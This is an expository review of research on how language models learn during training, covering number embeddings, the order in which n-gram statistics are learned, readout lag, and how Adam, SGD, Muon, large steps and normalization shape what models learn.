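
In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained language models, but studied numbers instead of months. They trained transformers with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Each number from 0 to 999 had its own token. The number embeddings of many language models contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

Fu and colleagues altered the training text in several ways and measured the waves in the resulting embeddings. They also trained a linear probe, which is a linear classifier applied to a model's vectors, to predict a number's last digit. They tested the probe on numbers outside its training set and scored it on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect accuracy.

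| Training text | Probe score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another sequence | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random by frequency | chance |

The waves remained after every alteration, even the last, which destroys all information about where a number occurs. The frequencies of numbers in text have the same periods, and those frequencies are enough to produce the waves. A wave with a period of 10 requires only that the average vectors for different last digits differ, but a probe can tell the digits apart only if those differences also stand out from the variation among numbers with the same last digit.

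The probe scores show that co-occurrence matters, although measuring only the waves would have led to the opposite conclusion. Because the researchers changed only the text, the scores are causal evidence for language models themselves. Numbers that share a last digit become linearly separable from the rest only if the text links numbers to their surroundings.

The same experiments are evidence against the idea that co-occurrence alone determines the geometry. On the original text, word2vec scored 29.3, lower than a transformer trained on sequences that each contained at most one number. An LSTM scored near chance unless Fu and colleagues added residual connections. Replacing the optimizer Muon with AdamW, a variant of Adam, lowered the transformer's score from 85.4 to 72.1. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry follows largely from principles that don't depend on the architecture.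 For numbers, this is true of the waves, but what a linear readout could extract from the vectors did depend on the architecture.

### Short patterns before long ones

The theories of early training also predict that models learn word frequencies and bigrams first and longer patterns later, and language models do seem to learn in this order. Chang and Bergen reported in 2022 that models first predict words by frequency, then roughly by bigram probabilities, and then in richer ways. In 2024, Belrose and colleagues found that the Pythia models' predictions move towards unigram and bigram statistics and later away from them. Also in 2024, Rende and colleagues found that transformers learn correlations among few tokens before correlations among many.

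Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) report the largest recent study in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They recorded the probabilities that 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights gave to words in ordinary sentences absent from each model's training data. They then correlated the logarithms of these probabilities with the log probabilities from n-gram counts, which predict a word from the preceding $n-1$ words. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequencies, then for bigrams, then for progressively longer sequences. As each new correlation rose, the earlier ones fell, and they fell further in larger models. Together, word frequency, n-gram probability and the similarity in meaning between a word and its context accounted for up to 98 percent of the variance in the models' predictions.

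These correlations overlap a good deal. One can split the log-probability of a word $x_t$ after two others into three parts:

$$\log p(x_t \mid x_{t-2}, x_{t-1}) = \log p(x_t) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-1}) + \mathrm{PMI}(x_t; x_{t-2} \mid x_{t-1}).$$

The first part is the word's frequency. Each PMI (pointwise mutual information) term measures how much one more preceding word changes the log-probability. Suppose "York" is one in 10,000 words overall but one in ten after "New". Its frequency then contributes −9.2 and "New" contributes +6.9, giving a log-probability of −2.3. A model that had learned only frequencies would still show some correlation with bigram and trigram probabilities, because both include the frequency term.

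*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) finds this effect in hidden states. In both models it examines, probes recover word frequency best. They recover the PMI terms much less well than the full bigram and trigram probabilities, especially for trigrams. The n-gram counts of Michaelov and colleagues also overlap because their method falls back on shorter sequences when a longer one never occurs in the training text. The successive peaks are still informative, because the predictions of a model that had learned only word frequencies would not shift away from those frequencies.

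The order is weak evidence for any particular theory of attention. Michaelov and colleagues saw it in transformers, in Mamba, and in RWKV, a modern recurrent network. They trained all three architectures on the same text, and from step 80 onwards the predictions of any two had a correlation of at least 0.93. A simpler explanation is that short sequences recur more often. Any sequence of five words contains several bigrams, each at least as common as the whole sequence, so the bigrams contribute to more gradient steps. The readout model also learns contexts faster when they make up a larger share of the text.

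None of these studies changed the training text to test whether the order of learning would change too. One such test would be to train a model on text in which the last word alone carries no information about the next word, but the last two words together do. If the order comes from the statistics of the text, the bigram stage should disappear.

### Hidden states ahead of the readout

Most of these dates come from a model's outputs, which depend on both the hidden states and the readout. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, point out that both are still changing during training. If the hidden state changes from $h$ to $h'$ between two checkpoints, and a token's readout row from $w$ to $w'$, the token's logit changes by

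$$h' \cdot w' - h \cdot w = (h' - h) \cdot w' + h \cdot (w' - w).$$

A correct answer can appear because the hidden state, the readout row, or both have improved, and the logits alone are not enough to tell which.

He and colleagues separate the effects of the hidden state and the readout with readout swaps, in which they multiply the hidden state from one checkpoint by the readout from another. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". When the same hidden state is combined with the readout from the end of training, the correct "are" becomes more probable than "is".

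They also use linear probes, which bypass every readout. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, but the readout rows for "is" and "are" have the same value in that entry. The entry then adds the same amount to both logits, so it can't affect the choice between the two verbs. A probe can still find it, because the probe learns its own direction from the correct labels. The model's choice of verb can reflect the subject's number only once the two rows differ in that entry, or once the hidden state encodes number in a direction where they already differ.

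In Pythia-6.9B, by step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, even for nouns outside the probe's training set. The model's own choice between singular and plural verbs was still at chance, and so was the best choice that any readout from an intermediate checkpoint could produce. Probes given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, so the information came from what the model had learned about the nouns.

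This result raises a question for the theory, because the gradient at a hidden state depends only on differences between readout rows. If the rows for "is" and "are" don't yet differ in a useful way, the model can't have learned to encode number from the choice between them. It may have learned this from other words that depend on number, or from predictions at later positions.

Swaps are harder to interpret than probes because the coordinates of the hidden states may rotate during training. He and colleagues therefore repeated the swaps after rotating the later readout to match the earlier one. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the readout from step 1,000 lowered the loss by 1.50 nats for Pythia-1B's hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. An intermediate readout remained the best choice in every language after the rotation. The result for the example with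 the keys is less reliable. Across similar sentences, the final readout raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 percent, but accuracy was only 56.6 percent after the rotation. The probes are therefore better evidence about subject number, though they show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

### When the readout reorganizes

To find when the readout itself changed during training, He and colleagues described every token's row at 32 checkpoints as a combination of a few directions from a shared dictionary. They then scored each stretch of training by how much those directions grew, shrank and rotated. In three Pythia models, the score peaked between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different architecture and training recipe, it peaked between 1 and 3 percent, but that peak was not clearly distinguishable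 from chance.

The readout rows acquired meaning at about the same time. He and colleagues trained probes to recognize 35 WordNet categories, such as animals, from these rows in Pythia-160M. Median accuracy rose from 50 percent at the start of pretraining to 87 percent at the end, and accuracy on 33 of the categories improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025), Papadimitriou and Prince tracked the input embeddings of two larger models and also found that linguistic structure forms early.

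Other measures change at different points in training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how hidden states vary within and between documents. In Pythia-1.4B, this geometry changed abruptly between steps 256 and 512. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that which of Pythia's representations are close together has largely settled by step 5,000, while measures of their overall shape take until about a quarter of the way through training to settle. A statement that a model learns something at a certain step therefore means little unless it specifies the measure used.

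A readout that lags behind is compatible with the theory of Im and colleagues, in which the readout changes first, because the weights that start to move first need not be the first to become useful. The lag does conflict with the simplest solvable models, in which the readout and the hidden states start with equal strengths and grow at the same rate.

### Changing the readout's learning rate

He and colleagues tested the cause of the lag by training small models, each with 31 million weights, from the same starting weights on the same text in the same order. Three runs differed only in the learning rate of the readout. A fourth used the normal rate but halved the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. For each run, they recorded when the typical dictionary direction in the readout was strongest and when the model's own outputs caught up with a probe for the frequency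 class of the next token.

| Readout's learning rate | Median peak of the directions | Outputs match the probe by |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | step 128 | step 2,048 |
| Normal | step 64 | step 1,024 |
| Fourfold | step 32 | step 1,024 |
| Normal, half the warm-up | step 64 | step 1,024 |

A faster readout developed earlier. In the slowest run, the hidden states from step 256 worked best with the readout from step 512, which lowered their loss by 0.91 nats. In the fastest run, every checkpoint worked best with its own readout. Because the researchers changed only the learning rate, these results are causal evidence that the readout's speed affects when an ability appears in the outputs.

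The unchanged result for the shorter warm-up is less informative. An optimizer like Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the rate rises in proportion to the step number during a warm-up of $T$ steps, the distance a readout weight can move in $t$ steps is proportional to $ct^2/T$, where $c$ is the readout's multiplier. Quadrupling $c$ therefore halves the number of steps needed to cover a given distance, which agrees with the table. Halving $T$ reduces the number of steps only by a factor of 1.4, a shift that could easily be missed with checkpoints at steps 32, 64 and 128.

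After 270 million tokens, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's, but after 10 billion tokens the losses of all the runs were within 0.06 nats of one another. Two models can therefore appear, from their outputs, to acquire an ability at different times mainly because their readouts learn at different speeds. The size of this effect in bigger models is uncertain, because He and colleagues trained each small model only once and the readout contains about 42 percent of its weights, compared with about 10 percent in Pythia-1B.

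## Where the assumptions depart from real training

Most of the derivations assume plain gradient descent with very small steps, exact averages over the training text, and a network without normalization or feed-forward layers. Real language model training violates all of these assumptions. Some differences affect only how quickly a model learns, but others change the solution it reaches or the features it forms.

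### Why rare words learn slowly

Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. If a vocabulary of 50,000 words follows the law exactly, words outside the 1,000 most common make up about a third of the text.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain why this slows gradient descent. In their simplest example, each word has one weight $w_k$ with the loss $w_k^2/2$, and the total loss counts each word in proportion to its frequency $\pi_k$. One step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w_k$ by $1 - \eta\pi_k$. The learning rate can't exceed $2/\pi_1$, or the most common word's weight would grow in magnitude at every step. At $\eta = 1/\pi_1$, gradient descent brings the most common word's weight to its optimum of zero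 in one step, but the thousandth most common word, if it is a thousandth as frequent, needs 693 steps just to halve its weight.

Adam largely avoids this problem because it divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount in whichever direction lowers the loss, so the frequency $\pi_k$ doesn't affect the update. Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar difference for cross-entropy when each word has its own context. Gradient flow takes longer for rarer contexts, as in the earlier analysis of the readout, while under sign descent a word's loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on its frequency.

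When a small GPT-2 was trained on Wikipedia text, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small sample of the data, made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. An experiment to test the cause added about 10,000 rare classes, with five images each, to a standard set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent then learned almost nothing about the half of the data in the rare classes, while Adam learned both halves. Each step used the whole dataset, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

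Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculate how the delay grows with the vocabulary size $d$. Their model predicts the next word from the current one, using squared error. After $t$ steps at the highest safe learning rate, gradient descent has learned roughly the $t$ most common words. Each word contributes to the loss in proportion to its frequency, so under Zipf's law the share of the excess loss that remains is about

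$$\varepsilon \approx 1 - \frac{\ln t}{\ln d}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t \approx d^{\,1-\varepsilon} .$$

With 32,000 words, gradient descent takes about 180 steps to remove half of the excess loss and about 11,000 to remove 90 percent. Sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs a number of steps that grows only like $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the vocabulary size. Kunstner and Bach estimate that this makes sign descent about 100 times faster than gradient descent for common vocabulary sizes. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) studies the same imbalance in a minimal model that keeps the softmax.

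### Other reasons for Adam's advantage

Adam can do better than SGD even when the data has no rare words. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, trained a transformer on human DNA, using a vocabulary of five symbols with nearly equal frequencies. SGD's final loss was still about 11 percent higher than Adam's, even after careful tuning. Rare classes also don't always produce a large gap. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one of Kunstner's image experiments with a more modern network and a limit on the size of the gradient, the gap shrank by 93 percent.

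In language models, however, much of Adam's advantage over SGD comes from the embedding and readout layers, where each token has its own weights. Zhang and colleagues trained a transformer with 50 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. SGD reached a loss of 3.995 and Adam 3.683. Using Adam for the readout alone closed 69 percent of that gap, and using it for the embeddings alone closed 33 percent. This fits the explanation based on word frequency but doesn't prove it.

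The comparison also depends on the batch size, the number of examples in each step. For a fixed amount of data, SGD usually did better than Adam with small batches and worse with large ones. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) finds that SGD can learn rare words with small batches, but does worse than Adam on words of every frequency with large ones. Small batches allow more steps for the same amount of data, which probably helps SGD more than Adam because SGD's learning rate can't be raised to suit the rare words. Kunstner and colleagues' experiments on whole datasets used the largest possible batch.

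### What Adam does to the readout

*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, by Sangsidhya Kar, shows that Adam can change where training ends as well as speed it up, so the derivations may not describe the end point. When a readout with a bias term for each token minimizes the loss, its average probability for a token equals that token's frequency. Kar finds that this equality fails under Adam for sufficiently rare tokens.

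Suppose a token appears in one of every $N$ batches. In the other batches, the gradient for its logit is the small probability $p$ that the model gives it, so each step pushes the logit down a little. When the token appears, one large step pushes it up. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes balance when $p$ equals the token's frequency. Under Adam, the running average of squared gradients jumps when the token appears, which shrinks the upward push. The average then decays, so the downward pushes grow until the token appears again.

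Kar solves this exactly for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Let $\beta_2$ be the fraction of the running average that survives each step, and let $\kappa = N(1-\beta_2)$. At a fraction $s$ of the way through the gap, the downward push has grown by a factor of $e^{\kappa s/2}$. Averaging this factor over the gap gives the balance point for large $N$:

$$\frac{p}{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{\int_0^1 e^{\kappa s/2}\,ds} = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2} - 1)} .$$

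When $\kappa = 1$, the token gets 77 percent of the probability it should have, and when $\kappa = 10$ it gets 3 percent. Lowering the learning rate doesn't help, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes by the same factor.

A small language model trained on artificial data using Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ typically predicted the rarest tokens at about 7 percent of their true frequency. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 brought this to 94 percent. The bias was larger than the formula predicts because tokens appear at irregular intervals, and long gaps add disproportionately to the bias. In large-scale pretraining, though, few tokens are rare enough for this bias to matter. With 4 million tokens per batch and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens that occur less than once in 80 million.

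Adam also moves all the readout rows in a common direction. Gradient descent and Muon keep the average row fixed, because the prediction errors sum to zero. A shared shift has no effect on the model's probabilities, but it changes the angles between rows. Anyone comparing a trained readout with the angles predicted by neural collapse, where the average row is zero, should subtract the average first.

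### Muon and feed-forward layers

Muon evens out the learning of common and rare items more than Adam does. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, study a single matrix that stores facts by mapping each question's vector to its answer's vector. The question vectors are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the answer vectors.

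Suppose there are 1,000 facts, and 200 of them are each 16 times as common as the rest. One step of gradient descent from zero raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to the fact's frequency. If the step is large enough to give the common facts a probability of 90 percent, the rare ones reach only 0.18 percent. The singular values of the gradient reflect these frequencies. Muon makes the singular values equal, so every fact reaches about 90 percent together. Wang and colleagues prove that this balance persists over many steps. How evenly sign descent learns the facts depends on how the vectors line up with the individual weights. If each fact has its own coordinate, sign descent is as balanced as Muon, but for some other arrangements it leaves large differences between facts.

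They also trained a language model with 160 million weights, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest. Adam always trained the embeddings and readout.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Values and attention outputs | 3.764 |
| Second feed-forward matrix | 3.702 |
| Values, attention outputs and all feed-forward matrices | 3.586 |
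| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 |

Changing the optimizer for one feed-forward matrix per layer helped more than changing it for the value and output matrices. Theorems about attention that leave out feed-forward layers therefore omit a part of the network where the choice of optimizer matters a lot. Changing the optimizer for the queries and keys, whose limiting directions many of those theorems describe, made little difference here.

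Muon's advantage on rare facts also appeared in practice. The same kind of model learned biographical details of more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. It did well on the most frequent people with Muon, Adam and SGD, but it learned the rare ones faster with Muon than with Adam and had difficulty learning them with SGD. This result, like Muon's effect on the order in which attention heads grow, weakens the common prediction that models learn strong patterns first.

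### Steps too large for gradient flow

Gradient flow is a good approximation only if the learning rate $\eta$ is small compared with the inverse of the loss's curvature. For the loss $s x^2/2$, which has curvature $s$, one step multiplies $x$ by $1 - \eta s$. If $s$ is greater than $2/\eta$, then $x$ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1, this happens when the curvature exceeds 20.

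In real networks, the curvature often rises until it reaches this limit. Simon and colleagues describe experiments from 2021 in which Cohen and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier, using the whole dataset at each step. The sharpness, which is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there while the loss kept falling unevenly. Cohen and colleagues called this the edge of stability.

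A loss with two variables illustrates why training doesn't blow up:

$$L(x, s) = \tfrac12\, s x^2 - \tfrac12\, s .$$

Under gradient flow, $x$ shrinks to zero and the curvature $s$ rises forever. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 starts similarly, but once $s$ passes 20, $x$ swings back and forth by growing amounts. The gradient for $s$ is $(x^2 - 1)/2$, so when $x^2$ exceeds 1, each step lowers $s$. The two effects balance at $s = 20$ and $x = \pm 1$, where every step flips the sign of $x$ and leaves $s$ unchanged. Damian and colleagues gave a general account of this self-stabilization in 2022.

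In 2025, Cohen and colleagues showed that one can describe the average path through these oscillations by a new differential equation, called a central flow. When the weights oscillate in a single direction, it has the form

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla S, \qquad \sigma^2 = -\frac{2\,\nabla L \cdot \nabla S}{\lVert \nabla S \rVert^2},$$

where $S$ is the sharpness and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared size of the oscillation. The second formula follows from requiring $S$ to stay at $2/\eta$. In the example, it gives $\sigma^2 = 1$, as it should. The learning rate therefore affects the path as well as the speed, because it determines when the penalty on curvature begins.

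According to Simon and colleagues, central flows closely match the training of realistic networks for several optimizers, as long as each step uses the whole dataset. Mini-batches also steer training towards lower curvature, more strongly when they are small, but theorists have described this effect precisely only in special cases. It is also unclear why curvature rises in nonlinear networks, or how the penalty on curvature changes the features they learn. A derivation based on gradient flow may therefore remain accurate beyond the edge of stability, but the derivation itself does not guarantee this.

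### How normalization creates a feature

Transformers usually rescale the hidden state to a standard length before passing it to the next component. In its simplest form, normalization replaces a vector $v$ with $\hat v = v/\lVert v \rVert$. If $u$ is the gradient with respect to $\hat v$, the gradient with respect to $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{u - (u \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v}{\lVert v \rVert} .$$

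The subtraction removes the part of the gradient that points along $v$, because changing the length of $v$ doesn't affect the output. The division makes the gradient smaller when $v$ is long. For example, if $v = (1, 1)$ and $u = (0, 1.575)$, the gradient for $v$ is $(-0.56, 0.56)$. The first entry changes too, although its gradient after normalization was zero.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues show in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) that this can determine which features a model has. In many language models, a linear classifier can predict from the hidden states whether a statement is true. To explain why, they train models on pairs of statements such as "The capital of France is Paris. Churchill's nationality is British." In each pair, either both answers are correct or both are random. A model that detects a false first answer can therefore predict the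 second one better, by assigning a lower probability to the answer it has memorized. Real text has some of this structure. In a collection of news articles, two claims from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be by chance.

Their simplest model has one attention layer that gives all earlier tokens equal weight. It learns a value vector for "France" that points towards "Paris" and away from "France", and a value vector for "Paris" that does the opposite. When a true statement pairs "France" with "Paris", the two vectors largely cancel. When a false statement pairs "France" with "Rome", their vectors don't cancel in this way, so the hidden state is longer. At this stage, the length of the hidden state differs between true and false statements, but no linear classifier can separate them.

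Before normalization, the hidden state is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the answer, so any linear score has the form $a(x) + b(y)$. In the model, each subject has its own correct answer, so every subject and every answer appears equally often among the true pairs and among the false pairs. The average score is therefore the same for both groups, and no threshold can separate them.

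Normalization turns the difference in length into a difference in direction. Suppose all hidden states share a component of size 1, and a false statement adds a perpendicular component of size 1. After normalization, the shared component is 1 for true statements and 0.71 for false ones, so a linear classifier can separate them. The logits shrink in the same way after a false statement, which makes the model's predictions less confident.

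The gradient formula also helps explain how the cancelling vectors form. Once the value vector for "France" points towards "Paris", the hidden state contains both "France" and "Paris". Normalization fixes the total length, so the model can increase the share of "Paris" by reducing that of "France". A derivation that left out normalization would therefore miss the cancelling vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three very large gradient steps, two on the first answer and one on the second, produce the full pattern in a version of the model without position vectors.

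A one-layer model with all its weights trained memorized the facts within 1,000 batches but began to encode truth only after about 7,500. As predicted, a classifier succeeded after normalization but not before it. Models with feed-forward layers, trained on short factual sentences, went through the same two phases.

The evidence from a large language model is less direct. In Llama-3-8B, putting two false sentences instead of two true ones before a statement made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Moving the hidden states in the direction of truth partly reversed this effect. These results support the idea that models use information about truth, but they don't show that normalization produces that information. Ravfogel and colleagues think their mechanism may be one of several.

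### A single pass through the text

Many theorems describe a limit that training reaches only after far more passes through the data than pretraining makes. Zhang and colleagues used SGD and Adam to train a model on 10 million tokens of children's stories for 80 epochs. SGD was slower, but both eventually brought the training loss close to zero. When they trained on a billion tokens of web text for a single epoch, SGD never caught up with Adam.

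When a model can fit its data completely, the choice of optimizer mostly affects how quickly the training loss reaches its minimum. Training that makes a single pass over the data stops long before that point, so optimizers that differ in speed produce different final models. Theories of the path that training takes are therefore more relevant to pretraining than theories of its limit, provided they describe the optimizer actually used.

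### What a theory of training could predict

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of real training is possible despite these many departures from the assumptions, if it aims to predict aggregates such as the loss or the sharpness instead of individual weights. Physicists can similarly predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Simon and colleagues want numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and an account of where the theory stops working. They expect it to fail for many small or handcrafted networks.

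The analysis of very wide networks is the best practical example of theory guiding real training. If a network's output is scaled by one over the square root of its width, its hidden states barely change during training, so it learns no new features. Scaling the output by one over the width instead lets the hidden states change, so the network can learn features. This analysis led to rules for adjusting the learning rate as a model grows, so engineers can find a good value on a small model and use it for a large one. Other regularities still lack such a derivation. For example, the loss of language models falls as a predictable power of their size, data and computing power, but no theory can reliably calculate the exponents in advance.

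Simon and colleagues also address the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the most interesting phenomena appeared only recently and that experiments are now cheap. They accept that solvable models are primitive compared with language models and that a full account will take a long time, but point out that partial theories, like the one about learning rates, are already useful. Some critics think the field really needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues agree that one is necessary, along with a theory of how networks learn from data.

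Another objection is that the high-level behaviour that matters is too far removed from a model's weights. Simon and colleagues reply by dividing the work, comparing the theory of training to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. They consider a theory of training too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, which is a significant concession for anyone hoping to derive a model's features. For example, the theory predicts a circle for the months, but people have to recognize that the circle represents the calendar.

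Research on optimizers raises the harder objection that the important quantities may depend on too many details. Zhang and colleagues moved the advantage on one image dataset from SGD to Adam by changing a network's normalization, its nonlinearity and the type of its convolutions. They did find that the advantage generally shifts towards Adam as batches grow, and they propose a mathematical model that reproduces this pattern. Depending on the model's constants, however, either optimizer can do better at every batch size, or the advantage can pass from SGD to Adam as batches grow. The model rules out only a shift from Adam to SGD. Because Zhang and colleagues chose the constants for illustration instead of measuring them in real networks, the model can't yet predict the batch size at which the shift will occur.

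A similar doubt applies to representations. Simon and colleagues find it encouraging that different networks often develop similar representations, since a shared pattern may have a simple explanation. But they also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who show that the apparent similarity depends heavily on how one measures it. Fu and colleagues' results on number embeddings also support this, since the embeddings shared the periodic waves but the last digit was not equally readable from all of them.

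Simon and colleagues give safety as one reason to continue. They argue that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate, and that theory could test assumptions that interpretability research relies on, such as the idea that features correspond to directions. They answer the objection that AI will understand itself before people do by saying that human experts will probably stay involved and that theory is useful in the meantime. The prediction about experts could easily prove wrong. They also argue that people will need to oversee AI systems in any case, and that a theory people can understand would help.
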